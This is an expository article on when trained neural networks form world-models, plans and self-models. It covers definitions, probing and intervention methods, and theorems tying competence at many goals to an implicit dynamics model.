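# Which task demands lead trained AI systems to form world-models, plans and self-models

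## What it means for a network to contain a world-model, a plan or a self-model

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters. An automatic process called training adjusts these numbers a little at a time until the network scores well on some task. The score measures only how well the network does the task, so two networks can earn the same score using different methods.

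Driving directions are a simple example. An engineer can map every street and intersection in a city and search the map for a route. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, describe an alternative, which is to train a network to predict the next turn from a large collection of past trips, each written as a list of turns. The network might learn something equivalent to the street map, or it might memorise many trips and learn some rules for splicing them together. A passenger on an ordinary journey could not tell which. The difference matters when the city closes a bridge, because a map can be searched for another route, while memorised trips help only if somebody once drove that detour.

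A *world-model* is a network's internal representation of the process behind its data. An internal street map is one example. Some trained networks also seem to form plans for future actions, and some represent facts about themselves. Whether training produces these structures must depend partly on the *task demands*, the features of the training task or data that affect which internal solutions score well. Examples include hidden information and a long delay between an action and its reward. Training *selects for* a structure when networks that have it score better on the task than networks without it, or when training finds networks that have it more readily. Working out which demands select for a world-model requires a way to tell whether a given network has one, which is difficult.

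### Training by prediction and by reward

A network trained by prediction receives the start of a sequence and assigns a probability to each possible next item. Training then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the item that actually came next. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, first learn this way from enormous amounts of text. Researchers call this method *next-token prediction*, where a token is a word or part of a word.

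In reinforcement learning, the network controls an *agent*, a program that takes in observations, picks actions and receives a numerical reward. Training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. The agent's *policy* is the resulting rule for choosing its next action based on everything it has observed so far. Designers give some agents a component that predicts the environment. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, contrasts this model-based approach with the model-free one, in which the agent learns a policy, or estimates of future reward, directly from experience.

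Model-free agents and language models are the puzzling cases, because nobody built a world-model into them and training doesn't score either on having one.

### World-models

Zhu says the term "world model" remains loosely defined. People apply it to video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together, and on one view every policy implicitly contains a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) had watched heated conversations in which it was unclear what anyone was arguing about, so in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* they set out to give the term a meaning that experimenters could test.

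Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world $W$ is a real living room with the robot in it. A camera turns the room into an image, by a function $\alpha$. The network processes the image in two stages: $f_1$ turns it into *activations*, the numbers that the network's units take on while it works, and $f_2$ turns the activations into motor commands. Now take a much simpler object $M$, the robot's place on a floor plan. A person could get $M$ from the room directly, by a function $\varphi$. The network contains $M$ as a world-model if some simple function $g$ gets the same answer from the activations, so that for every state $w$ of the room

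$$\varphi(w) = g(f_1(\alpha(w))).$$

The function $g$ must be simple, and experimenters usually require it to be linear, a weighted sum of activations. Without this limit, $g$ could be a second network that works out the robot's position itself from any activations that still preserve the image. Its success would then not show that the original network had worked out the position.

Simplicity is not enough, though, and most of the paper is about ruling out trivial cases. Li and colleagues call a world-model *learned* only if no equally simple function recovers $M$ from the input itself. If radio beacons in the living room sent the robot its coordinates, the coordinates would appear in the network's activations, but only because they were already in the input. The input can also contain the system's state in less obvious ways. A theorem of Floris Takens implies that, for a system whose state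 has $n$ dimensions, $2n+1$ successive readings of a single quantity are generally enough to reconstruct the whole state. A network that predicts such readings may therefore seem to have learned a model of the system when a few successive readings already provided an equivalent one.

Similarly, Li and colleagues call a world-model *emergent* if no simple function recovers it from the network's output. A network trained to report its position on a floor plan will represent that position, but the representation isn't emergent in this sense because the output already gives the position.

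The remaining condition is use. The activations might carry the robot's position while the motors depend on something else entirely. A world-model is *causal* if it accounts for some aspect of what the network puts out:

$$h(f_2(z)) = \varphi_2(g(z)),$$

where $z$ stands for the activations, $h$ picks out the aspect of interest (say, the direction of travel) and $\varphi_2$ gives the direction that suits the position. If an experimenter alters the activations so that $g$ yields "beside the sofa", the robot should steer as though it were beside the sofa.

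Li and colleagues illustrate their conditions with a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative text when Radford's team fixed that unit at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The reviewer's mood alone does not determine the next character, so this world-model is causal but incomplete. Li and colleagues expect general-purpose systems to have at best *local* world-models, which hold only for some kinds of input. All their formulas also allow approximate equality, so a network can meet the conditions while also relying on crude heuristics. In that case, meeting them shows that the world-model explains part of the network's behaviour.

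### State, dynamics and belief

These criteria cover only one part of a world-model, the *state representation*, which encodes the current state. Another part, the *dynamics model*, predicts what would follow from each state and action. It is usually written as $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A system can have a state representation without a dynamics model. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might represent its exact position but nothing about what would happen if it drove off the top stair. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to later work.

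A third notion is needed under *partial observability*, when the current observation leaves out facts that matter for the choice. Suppose the flat has two similar bedrooms and the robot has lost track of which one it is in. Its best summary of the past is a *belief state*, a probability for each possibility. Zhu gives the standard recipe for keeping one up to date, which alternates between two steps. After each action, the dynamics model carries the old probabilities forward:

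$$b'(y) = \sum_x p(y \mid x, a)\, b(x),$$

where $b(x)$ is the probability that the robot gave to state $x$ before it took action $a$, and $b'(y)$ is the probability it gives to state $y$ afterwards. After each new observation $o$, Bayes' rule weights each figure by $p(o \mid y)$, the chance of seeing $o$ in state $y$, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$b''(y) = \frac{p(o \mid y)\, b'(y)}{\sum_x p(o \mid x)\, b'(x)}.$$

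Suppose the robot gives each bedroom a probability of 0.5 and then sees a window. If nine in ten views from the first bedroom show a window, and three in ten from the second do, the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. Carrying this belief forward when the robot acts uses the dynamics. So a network that keeps an accurate belief state must have something in its parameters that functions as a dynamics model, at least for the actions it takes, though perhaps not in a form that could be used to predict the effects of other actions.

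Definitions of a world-model differ in how much they require of a network. Zhu would count any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires a belief over possible states, a way of updating it, and a model of what actions do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes a weak sense, in which someone can decode the state of the world from the activations, from a strong sense, in which the representation must also be coherent, causally used and able to support generalisation. Li and colleagues fall between these two senses, since they require the representation to be used but don't require dynamics or coherence across the whole domain. The claim that a network "has a world-model" is therefore not very informative unless the reader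 knows which of these properties is meant.

### Planning

Definitions of planning used to assume that an agent had a built-in model of its environment, so they couldn't be used to ask whether a model-free agent plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this assumption. It defines a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. Under its definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions.

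Each part of the definition rules out some systems. A robot vacuum that turns towards its dock at dusk may do so because training rewarded turning at dusk. In that case the benefit comes much later, but the robot forms no course of action, so it does not plan. A robot that runs through a fixed routine of ten moves may represent all ten in advance, but it is not planning if it never checks where they lead. A network that computes a good route is not planning either if the route has no effect on the wheels. A robot does plan if it chooses a route through the kitchen, predicts that a chair will block it, switches to the hall and then drives down the hall.

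Evaluation requires predicting what actions would do, so a network that plans must have at least a partial dynamics model. A network can have such a model without planning, because it can predict consequences without choosing anything. Evaluation is also the hardest condition to verify. Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They looked for plans that the agent abandoned or improved when they turned out to be infeasible, and they describe what they saw as suggestive. They relied more on interventions, in which they changed the plan and observed what the agent did.

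### Self-models

Writers on AI use "self-model" and related terms in several senses. As a working definition, a *self-model* is a representation of a fact about the system itself that passes the tests above: a simple function can recover the fact from the activations, no equally simple function can recover it from the input, and the representation influences what the system does.

By this definition the vacuum cleaner already has one. Its place on the floor plan is a fact about the room and equally a fact about the robot, and that is why the simplest self-models shade into ordinary world-models. Other kinds lie further from the room:

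- **Body and effects.** *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) gives the human example of reaching for a cup, where an internal model converts the cup's place in the visual field into coordinates for the hand.
- **Knowledge.** A system may represent whether it is likely to get a question right.
- **Dispositions.** It may represent how it tends to behave in situations other than the present one.
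- **Internal states.** Battery charge and motor temperature are the obvious ones for a robot.

A system can have one of these without the others. For example, a robot arm can have an excellent model of its own joints without representing anything about what it knows.

These definitions make no claim about consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness means having subjective experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red, and *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that capacities such as spatial orientation and monitoring one's own knowledge could in principle exist without this. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) requires a self-model for emotion in an AI system, but not a conscious one. Its standard for a self-model is stricter than the working definition in that the self-model must tie together an agent's history and commitments. It is looser in that any "functionally privileged" organisation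 will do, even one that isn't a representation the system consults.

### Four hard cases

Li and colleagues observe that it is easy to write a program that predicts every next board in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and that it seems unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game. A table of best replies would play perfectly and raise the same doubt. The sequences "centre, corner, edge" and "edge, corner, centre" produce the same board, but they occupy separate rows, and nothing in the program connects them. Someone could write a function that maps row numbers to boards, but it would have to be about as long as the table, so it would not be simple. The table does not plan either, though whoever compiled it may have.

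Tic-tac-toe is also a poor test because the board can be read almost directly from a list of moves. Marks never move or vanish, so the first player holds the squares named in the odd-numbered moves. Any network trained on such lists would fail the "learned" condition, however it worked. In Othello, a move can flip discs placed much earlier, so the board is much harder to read from the list.

*Agentic Large Language Models* lists among the evidence for world-models that researchers could decode the coordinates of cities from the activations of Llama-2, a language model. Li and colleagues think it would take more work to show that this world-model is learned. They point out that simple linear summaries of how often words appear near each other in a large body of text already reflect a fair amount of geography, as well as relations such as that between a country and its capital. Their caution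 seems right, but the network did acquire something in training, since a prompt that contains the word "Paris" does not contain these counts. It may have acquired only word statistics whose structure happens to resemble a map. An experiment that shifted a city's coordinates inside the network and then checked its answers about distance and direction would be more informative than further decoding.

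Suppose a robot's controller receives a reading from a battery gauge and heads for the dock when the reading drops below a threshold. The controller uses a fact about the robot, but the gauge supplies that fact, so this is no more a learned self-model than the beacon coordinates were a learned map. If the controller discards each reading after acting on it, it also lacks what *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* calls internal embodiment, the persistent modelling of an agent's own internal state. If the gauge were removed and the network learned to estimate the robot's charge from how long and how hard the motors had run, it would have a learned self-model, even though the robot returns to the dock in time in both cases.

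*A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) reports a definition of "self-cognition" on which a language model must identify itself as an AI model and also show some understanding of itself. Saying "I am an AI" is not enough to meet this definition, because the model may have memorised the reply from training examples that pair it with the question "What are you?". Any representation of being an AI that exists only to produce that sentence also fails the "emergent" condition, since the task forced the model to form it. A model's self-description can also be only loosely connected to facts about the model. In a demonstration on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers held an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its original value, and the model identified itself as the bridge. Better evidence would be an internal state that represents the fact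 that the model is an AI and affects both its self-description and other behaviour, such as whether it offers to meet a user for coffee, so that changing the state alone changes them together.

### Probes, interventions and behavioural tests

Experimenters call the function $g$ a *probe*. To build one, they run the trained network on many inputs, record the activations, label each record with the fact of interest, and train a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. They test the classifier on records it has not seen. If it does well, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple classifier can extract.

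Probe results can mislead in known ways. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) explains why small probes are preferred: if a small probe can extract information from a network's activations, the network surely can too, whereas a more powerful probe might extract information that the network cannot. A small probe's failure is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because the network may be able to extract what the probe cannot. A successful probe may also have picked up the wrong fact. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of the language model LLaMA. The probes worked well on the original statements, but their accuracy collapsed on negated versions, in some cases to below chance, which shows that they had not learned to detect truth. Good experiments therefore include a baseline.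 Bush and colleagues trained matching probes on the agent's raw observations to see how much of the success came from the probe and the input alone.

Even a sound probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe decodes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a reliable mapping from a model's internal states to some state of affairs does not prove that the model represents it, since different models can share a similar internal geometry while responding to different properties of the input.

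An *intervention* tests directly whether the network uses the information. The experimenter changes the activations and checks whether behaviour changes as expected if they carry the supposed content. The simplest version uses a direction $w$ along which a probe detects, for example, "disc is mine". The experimenter adds $w$ to the activations and checks whether the network plays as if the disc had changed hands, as a network trained on Othello moves did. The effect has to be specific. In Yetman's example, removing a state thought to encode parts of speech should damage grammar. If it damages only the ability to tell dogs from horses, the hypothesis was wrong. A null result is hard to interpret because networks often hold the same information in several places, so an intact copy can compensate for an altered one. Interventions also require access to the network's internals, which outside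 researchers lack for many commercial systems.

A *behavioural test* needs no access to the network's internals, but many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Yetman imagines Maha, who is driving home along a memorised route when her partner asks her to collect the children from school. She may get there by using a map in her head, by trying every street, or by turning right at each junction out of habit in a town where that happens to work. She may also have a map and still fail because of roadworks. Well-chosen tests can narrow the options. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 cannot supply 13 × 12, so success on problems unlike anything in the training data counts against pure memorisation. It does not rule out a *shortcut*, a rule that works on the data without representing the process that produced them.

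*Agentic Large Language Models* surveys how much evidence of each kind exists. For language models on their own, research using probes and interventions has progressed furthest on world-models, mainly in narrow domains such as board games. There is almost no such research on language models as they act as agents in an environment.

### Internals or behaviour

When these methods disagree, Li and colleagues give priority to evidence about a system's internals. They do not assume that a system with perfect accuracy has a world-model because, they argue, the current disputes are about how systems work, which affects whether good performance will carry over to new conditions. Their position goes back to 1981, when the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, whose programmers had stored a sensible reply to everything a judge might ask. *A Philosophical Introduction to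 Language Models* (2024) cites this example as the origin of psychologism, the view that intelligence depends on both behaviour and the internal processing that produces it.

Vafa and colleagues instead define a world-model by behaviour, at least for worlds with a finite set of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A model recovers the world if, after every valid sequence, the continuations it can produce are exactly the valid ones. Their tests use only sequences, so they apply to a system of any design. This standard is attractive because a decodable state guarantees little. Their taxi-route networks appeared to encode the current location but still failed the behavioural tests. Anyone relying on such a system for routes has good reason to care more about the failure than the encoding.

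*Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) tries to narrow the gap by treating behavioural tests as evidence about internal processes, never as the definition of them, though it concedes that Block's machine would pass some of the tests. Yetman includes behaviour in his definition of internal representation. On his account, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Whether behaviour counts as robust depends on the range of situations considered. The always-turn-right rule, for example, is robust in one town but doesn't work in the next. Two people who agree on every measurement may therefore still disagree about whether a state represents something if they have different ranges in mind.

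The two standards are closer than the rhetoric suggests. Suppose a network meets the behavioural definition perfectly. If two histories lead to states that permit different continuations, the network must be in different internal conditions after them, or it would continue both in the same way. Its internal condition therefore determines the state of the world, so some function maps the first to the second, though it need not be simple. A network that merely stores its entire history meets this requirement trivially, and so does Blockhead. Competence alone doesn't establish whether the network has learned to group histories by the state they lead to or just stores them all.

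## The theorems that tie competence at many goals to a world-model

Several authors have tried to prove the minimum information a network must have about its environment, given its behaviour. They conclude that an agent that does well enough on enough different goals must carry the information that a world-model would contain. This is weaker than claiming that experimenters will find a map in the activations, because behaviour alone can't show how a network works.

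### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a system that produces events, a regulator that responds to them, and an outcome that depends on both. In one of their examples, the regulator is an airport's control tower and the events include aircraft positions and fuel levels. They called a regulator optimal if it makes the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by entropy.

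The proof considers a regulator that sometimes responds to the same event in different ways, leading to different outcomes. This regulator could lower the entropy of the outcomes by using one response more and the other less, so that the more common outcome becomes even more common. An optimal regulator therefore never varies its response to an event in a way that changes the outcome. It may still vary its response when the outcome stays the same, but the simplest optimal regulator gives one fixed response to each event, so its behaviour is a function $h: S \to R$ from system events to responses.

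Conant and Ashby called this function a model of the system. They concluded that designers of regulators must now make models, and that a brain that keeps its owner alive must model its environment.

But the function can be constant. If a room's window keeps the weather out completely when shut, a regulator that always keeps it shut allows no variation inside and is therefore optimal. Its rule assigns "shut" to rain, frost and sunshine alike, so it counts as a model of the weather even though it contains no information about the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *General agents contain world models* and point out that the theorem establishes only that the regulator's behaviour is deterministic. Even a function that isn't constant is just a list of responses and predicts nothing. The entropy measure also ignores which outcome the regulator produces, so a regulator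 that holds the room at freezing point does as well as one that keeps it warm.

### Changed environments and changed goals

In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt reached a stronger conclusion by considering a more demanding task, adapting to changes in the environment. They proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what. In the 2025 paper, Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goals instead, and they show that this requires strictly less knowledge. Suppose the state of a room has two parts, whether the lamp is on and whether a robot's camera gives a clear picture, and the first causes the second. An agent can pursue every goal perfectly if it knows the probability of each combination after each action. Almost any such set of probabilities would fit equally well if the clear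 picture caused the lamp to be on, so the agent doesn't need to know which causes which. It would need to know if the environment changed, for example if someone fitted a camera that works in the dark.

### How either-or goals reveal probabilities

The environment in the 2025 theorem has a finite number of states. At each step the agent sees the current state $s$ and takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to state $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. These probabilities never change, the agent has at least two actions, and it can eventually get from any state to any other.

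The simplest goals are to be in a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues combine these into sequences that the agent must complete in order. The number of sub-goals in the sequence is the *goal depth*, $n$. They also join sequences with "or", as in their example of a maintenance robot that must either carry out a series of repair steps on a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

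An agent is a rule that takes the history so far and a goal and returns an action, without any randomness. Its *failure rate* $\delta$ measures its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible performance. For every goal of depth $n$ or less, the agent must satisfy

$$\Pr(\text{success}) \ge (1-\delta) \times \text{the best possible } \Pr(\text{success}).$$

If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 40% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must achieve it at least 36% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent was built or trained. Richens and colleagues use "world-model" to mean a set of estimates $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ with limited error, which is a dynamics model in the sense used here.

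Now suppose an observer wants to find out one of these probabilities from the agent's behaviour. A robot vacuum cleaner is in the hall, the kitchen has a raised door sill, and driving forward gets the robot over it with probability $P = 0.3$. The observer gives the robot a goal with two halves:

- reverse first, then make $m$ attempts to cross the sill and succeed at most $k$ times; or
- turn first, then make $m$ attempts and succeed more than $k$ times.

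The robot can always return to the hall and try again, with no time limit. Its first action doesn't affect the crossings and only commits it to one half of the goal. To do as well as possible, it should commit to the more likely half.

With ten attempts, the chance of at most two crossings is 0.38 and the chance of at most three is 0.65. So an optimal robot turns first when $k$ is 0, 1 or 2, and reverses first when $k$ is 3 or more. The observer raises $k$ step by step, sees the switch at 3, and infers from the robot's choices alone that $P$ is near 3/10.

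A less competent robot has more freedom in where it switches. If $\delta = 0.1$, it must still switch at 3, because the wrong choice at $k=2$ or $k=3$ would give it only about 62% or 54%, respectively, of the best available chance. If $\delta = 0.9$, it may choose any half that offers at least a tenth of the best chance, so it can switch anywhere from 1 to 5. More attempts narrow this range, since the share of successes in a long series is rarely far from $P$.

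Each attempt uses two sub-goals (get into position and drive, then end up in the kitchen or elsewhere), and the opening action adds one, so $m$ attempts make a goal of depth $2m+1$. In terms of depth, Richens and colleagues prove that

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.3$ the largest possible error is:

| Goal depth $n$ | $\delta = 0.1$ | $\delta = 0.9$ |
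|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.34 | 1.02 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

An agent that handles only short goals can have a very poor model. At depth 5, which allows two attempts, even the better agent's estimate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.64, and the worse agent's could be any value. At depth 500, an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must still encode $P$ to within 0.09. So goal depth can make up for a high failure rate, provided that the rate is no higher on the long goals.

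Rare events are an exception. If $P = 0.001$, the estimate from an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 500$ can be wrong by 0.002, which is twice the probability. Richens and colleagues take this to mean that imperfect agents need only a sparse model that covers the more common transitions. The estimates are exact for impossible and certain transitions, because an agent with any failure rate below 1 can never choose the half of a goal that has no chance of success.

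### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. The agents learned from random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. The procedure used only the agents' choices. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents that had seen 500 steps and 0.034 for those that had seen 10,000.

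Every agent failed some goals completely, so $\delta = 1$ and the theorem guarantees nothing. The procedure still worked, and the average error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ as agents became able to handle deeper goals with low average regret.

These agents were model-based by design: each one estimated the transition probabilities from its random walk and planned with its estimates. The experiment therefore tested whether the procedure could recover a model that the experimenters had put there, and it gives no evidence about whether training would produce one. The procedure recovered the models well. Most of the remaining error was probably in the agents' own models, because a walk of 10,000 steps allows about a hundred visits to each pair of state and action, and frequencies counted over a hundred visits are typically off by around 0.03.

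### Goals that end after one step

At $n = 1$ the bound is useless, because its denominator is zero. That could mean that agents with very short goals need no model, or only that the proof doesn't cover them. Richens and colleagues settled the question with a second theorem, about optimal *myopic agents*, which always take the action most likely to bring about one of the desired states at the next step. They proved that such an agent's choices place no limit on any transition probability.

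The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so any pattern of choices is consistent with any probability of reaching the kitchen, from 0 to 1.

A myopic agent's ranking of actions still carries information about them, so this result is narrower than "myopic agents know nothing about their actions". Suppose the robot's goal is to be in the kitchen at the next step, and it drives forward instead of turning left. Its choice shows that driving forward is at least as likely to get it there as turning left. That rules out an environment in which driving forward succeeds 20% of the time and turning left 90%. The choice doesn't show how likely either action is to succeed, since both chances could be close to 0 or close to 1.

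This also holds when actions make a difference. A second environment could usually pick the next state from a fixed distribution, whatever the agent does, but occasionally follow the original probabilities. For each one-step goal, the same action is best in both environments. Yet changing the fixed distribution can move any single transition probability in the second environment to almost any value between 0 and 1.

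So an optimal myopic agent encodes the best action for every set of target states. With 20 states there are about a million such sets for each starting state, so the agent holds a good deal of information about the effects of actions. Richens and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that one-step goals require only the best action. This information isn't enough to simulate the environment, but someone could use it to find out which action is most likely to break a vase. Myopic training may therefore interest designers who want an agent without a detailed dynamics model, though the agent would still have some representation of what its actions do.

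### Average performance and random choices

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent stays within its allowed failure rate on every goal in the test set, never acts at random and always sees the full state. Few trained agents meet all three conditions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the first assumption with a limit on average regret and drops the other two.

The argument starts from a bet. Suppose an event has probability $\tfrac12 + \gamma$, and the agent must bet for or against it. The better bet wins with probability $\tfrac12+\gamma$ and the worse one with probability $\tfrac12-\gamma$. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability $w$, its regret, as a fraction of the best possible result, is

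$$w \cdot \frac{2\gamma}{\tfrac12+\gamma} = w \cdot c(\gamma), \qquad c(\gamma) = \frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.3$, $c(\gamma)$ is 0.75, so an agent with an average regret of 0.03 on bets of this kind makes the wrong bet at most 4% of the time. When $\gamma$ is close to zero, the event is nearly a coin flip and a wrong bet adds almost no regret, so low regret is little evidence that the agent usually bets correctly.

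The two halves of the sill-crossing goal are a bet of this kind, so Nayebi can apply the argument to all transitions and all values of $k$ at once, which gives an upper bound on the average error of the recovered model. The bound in the original theorem shrinks to zero as goals get deeper, but this one includes the average regret divided by $c(\gamma)$. Since $c(\gamma)$ is never more than 1, an average regret of 0.05 adds at least 0.05 to the bound however deep the goals are.

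Nayebi also shows that even a perfect result would leave open some questions about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the robot drove at the sill fast and slipped. The transition probabilities give its chance of crossing if it tries again slowly, but they do not determine whether it would have crossed on that occasion if it had gone slowly. No amount of skill at the test goals would determine that either.

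*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) still requires the agent to do well on every goal in the set, but also allows it to choose randomly. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent could meet a failure rate of 0.5 without any information about $P$. It could toss a coin to choose between the two halves of the goal, then carry out its choice as well as possible. It would succeed half the time, which is always at least half of the best possible chance.

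Cifuentes also found much simpler goals for estimating $P$. The original goals cover every order in which $k$ successes can fall among $m$ attempts, so they become enormous. The simpler ones offer a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. With $P = 0.3$, one crossing has a chance of 0.3, three failures in a row 0.34, and four in a row 0.24. An optimal agent therefore prefers three failures to one crossing, but one crossing to four failures. Those two choices put $P$ between 0.28 and 0.32, with goals no deeper than 9. The number of goals needed grows only in proportion to the depth, and the error shrinks roughly as $(\log n)/n$.

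### Hidden states and memory

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn when it can't see the whole state. Nayebi answers this using tests, each of which pairs a sequence of actions with a question about what the agent will observe as a result, such as "after turning left and driving forward, will the camera show the hall?" The agent bets yes or no before the actions take place.

Take the flat with two similar bedrooms again, and suppose that they look the same from where the robot is standing. In the first, turning left and driving forward leads to a view of the hall 80% of the time. In the second it does so 20% of the time. If the robot's memory is in the same condition in both rooms, it must bet the same way in both. It might always bet yes, always bet no, or choose at random, but its chance of being wrong in one room and its chance of being wrong in the other add up to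 one. Its average regret over the two rooms is then at least $c(\gamma)/2$. If confusions of this kind make up a share $q$ of the cases on which somebody evaluates the robot, its average regret overall is at least

$$\frac{q \cdot c(\gamma)}{2}.$$

Here $\gamma = 0.3$, so for $q = 0.2$ the minimum average regret is $0.2 \times 0.75 / 2 = 0.075$. A robot with average regret below 0.075 therefore can't have a memory that confuses its surroundings that often.

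Of these results, this one comes closest to showing what must be inside an agent, because it concerns the memory that the agent's choices depend on. It is still compatible with a robot that records everything it observes, since such a robot never confuses two histories. The theorem limits how much a memory can merge but lets it keep any amount of useless detail. To show that two capable agents must have equivalent memories, Nayebi has to also assume that neither keeps any distinction it doesn't need.

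An agent can also tell the rooms apart without having a belief state. The best bet is yes whether the chance of yes is 0.6 or 0.9, and Nayebi constructs two environments that have different probabilities but the same best bets. To recover the probabilities, the observer must offer finer choices, between betting on the test and taking a lottery with a known chance of winning. With ten lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, and an agent that never chooses wrongly, the typical error is at most 0.05. With a single lottery whose chance of winning is one half, the error can be as large as 0.5, because the agent's choice shows only whether the probability is above or below one half.

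Nayebi concludes from these results that, in general, a task forces an agent to make only the distinctions that the task tests. An agent that always says yes, like the constant policy that undermined the good regulator theorem, will have very low regret and need no memory if the right answer to nearly every test is yes. Nayebi therefore has to assume that the tests include a fair number of both confident yeses and confident noes.

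The principle also applies to longer-lasting conditions. If a wet floor reverses the right answer to some test, a robot that does well on both wet and dry days must keep track of whether the floor is wet. Nayebi compares such persistent variables to emotions, which also influence behaviour across many tasks. This comparison goes well beyond what the mathematics shows, because the mathematics applies equally to a single stored bit for "wet".

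Cifuentes treats hidden states differently. The recovery theorem still holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. A robot that can see nothing will eventually complete all its attempts at the sill by driving around at random, so only its first action matters, and it may achieve the goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes concedes that this is odd. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that saw no difference between states could be optimal without any information about the transition probabilities.

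### Goals that resemble questions

Cifuentes's explanation also exposes a weakness in the original proof, which hardly depends on skilful navigation. An agent that wanders at random passes the test as long as its first action is right, and choosing that action amounts to answering the question "am I likely to get past the sill more than $k$ times in $m$?" An agent that correctly answers every question in a finely graded series of this kind must encode the value of $P$, but this is much less surprising than the claim that general competence requires a world-model. Nayebi's tests are even more clearly questions, because the agent's bet affects only its score.

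Richens and colleagues would reply that the goals are simple either-or navigation tasks, that the proof needs only a small set of them, and that many other sets of tasks would probably also work. Cifuentes's runs of successes and failures support the last point. Some ordinary choices also have this either-or form. For example, the maintenance robot should attempt the repair if it is more likely to succeed at that than to find an engineer.

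One decision gives only one comparison, though. If the engineer is always at the next desk, the robot can do well without any idea of how likely the repair is to succeed. It needs an accurate estimate only if it faces many decisions with closely spaced alternatives, and none of these papers measures how often ordinary tasks provide them. Tasks with varied risks and long sequences of dependent steps are more likely to provide them than tasks in which one option is nearly always best.

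### Information that the agent may not use

The recovery procedure would also find a world-model in a plain table. The environment in the experiment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 50 values of $k$ for each, a table of the best opening actions would be a small file of about 100,000 rows. The procedure would recover accurate probabilities from the values of $k$ at which the best action switches, even though no row contains a probability and the table doesn't calculate any.

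Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) say they prove only that the policy encodes a world-model, and make no claim about whether the agent uses it to plan. The conference proceedings list their paper as *General agents need world models*, but the word "contain" in the other version of the title fits the proof better. They argue that the information must be present in a network's activations because the activations determine the policy. That is true of the activations for all the goals taken together, but the activations for any one goal need only determine which half to choose. Nothing guarantees that a simple probe could read $P$ from the activations, or that changing the value it reads would change what the agent does, so the theorem doesn't establish a world-model by the criteria of Li and colleagues.

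A reasonable argument goes further than the proof. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no table could cover them all. An agent that is competent at most of them must work out its choices from something more compact, and a dynamics model is the obvious candidate. This argument depends on the agent's limited size and very broad competence, and the proof relies on neither. Experiments on model-free agents that seem to plan are better evidence that a network uses such information.

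The conclusion that there is "no model-free path" to general agents means that, if the theorem's assumptions hold, an agent can't become competent at long and varied goals without acquiring the information in a world-model. A model-free agent might still acquire that information by trial and error. Richens and colleagues see the result as a reason to build agents with an explicit model, which can be easier to inspect and may learn from less data. Those advantages may be real, but they don't follow from the theorem.

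### Agents that fail some goals

Real agents do well at some things and fail completely at others, and a guarantee that covers every goal breaks down if the agent fails completely at even one. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers deterministic agents whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state. It shows that if such an agent is less than optimal, then for any failure rate $\delta$ below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, on which the agent does worse than that rate allows. Small shortfalls can compound. An agent that completes each step 99% as often as the best possible agent completes a hundred steps in a row only 37% as often. It is therefore misleading to hold $\delta$ at 0.9, let $n$ grow and conclude that even bad agents must have excellent models, because a bad agent's failure rate will usually exceed 0.9 before $n$ gets very large.

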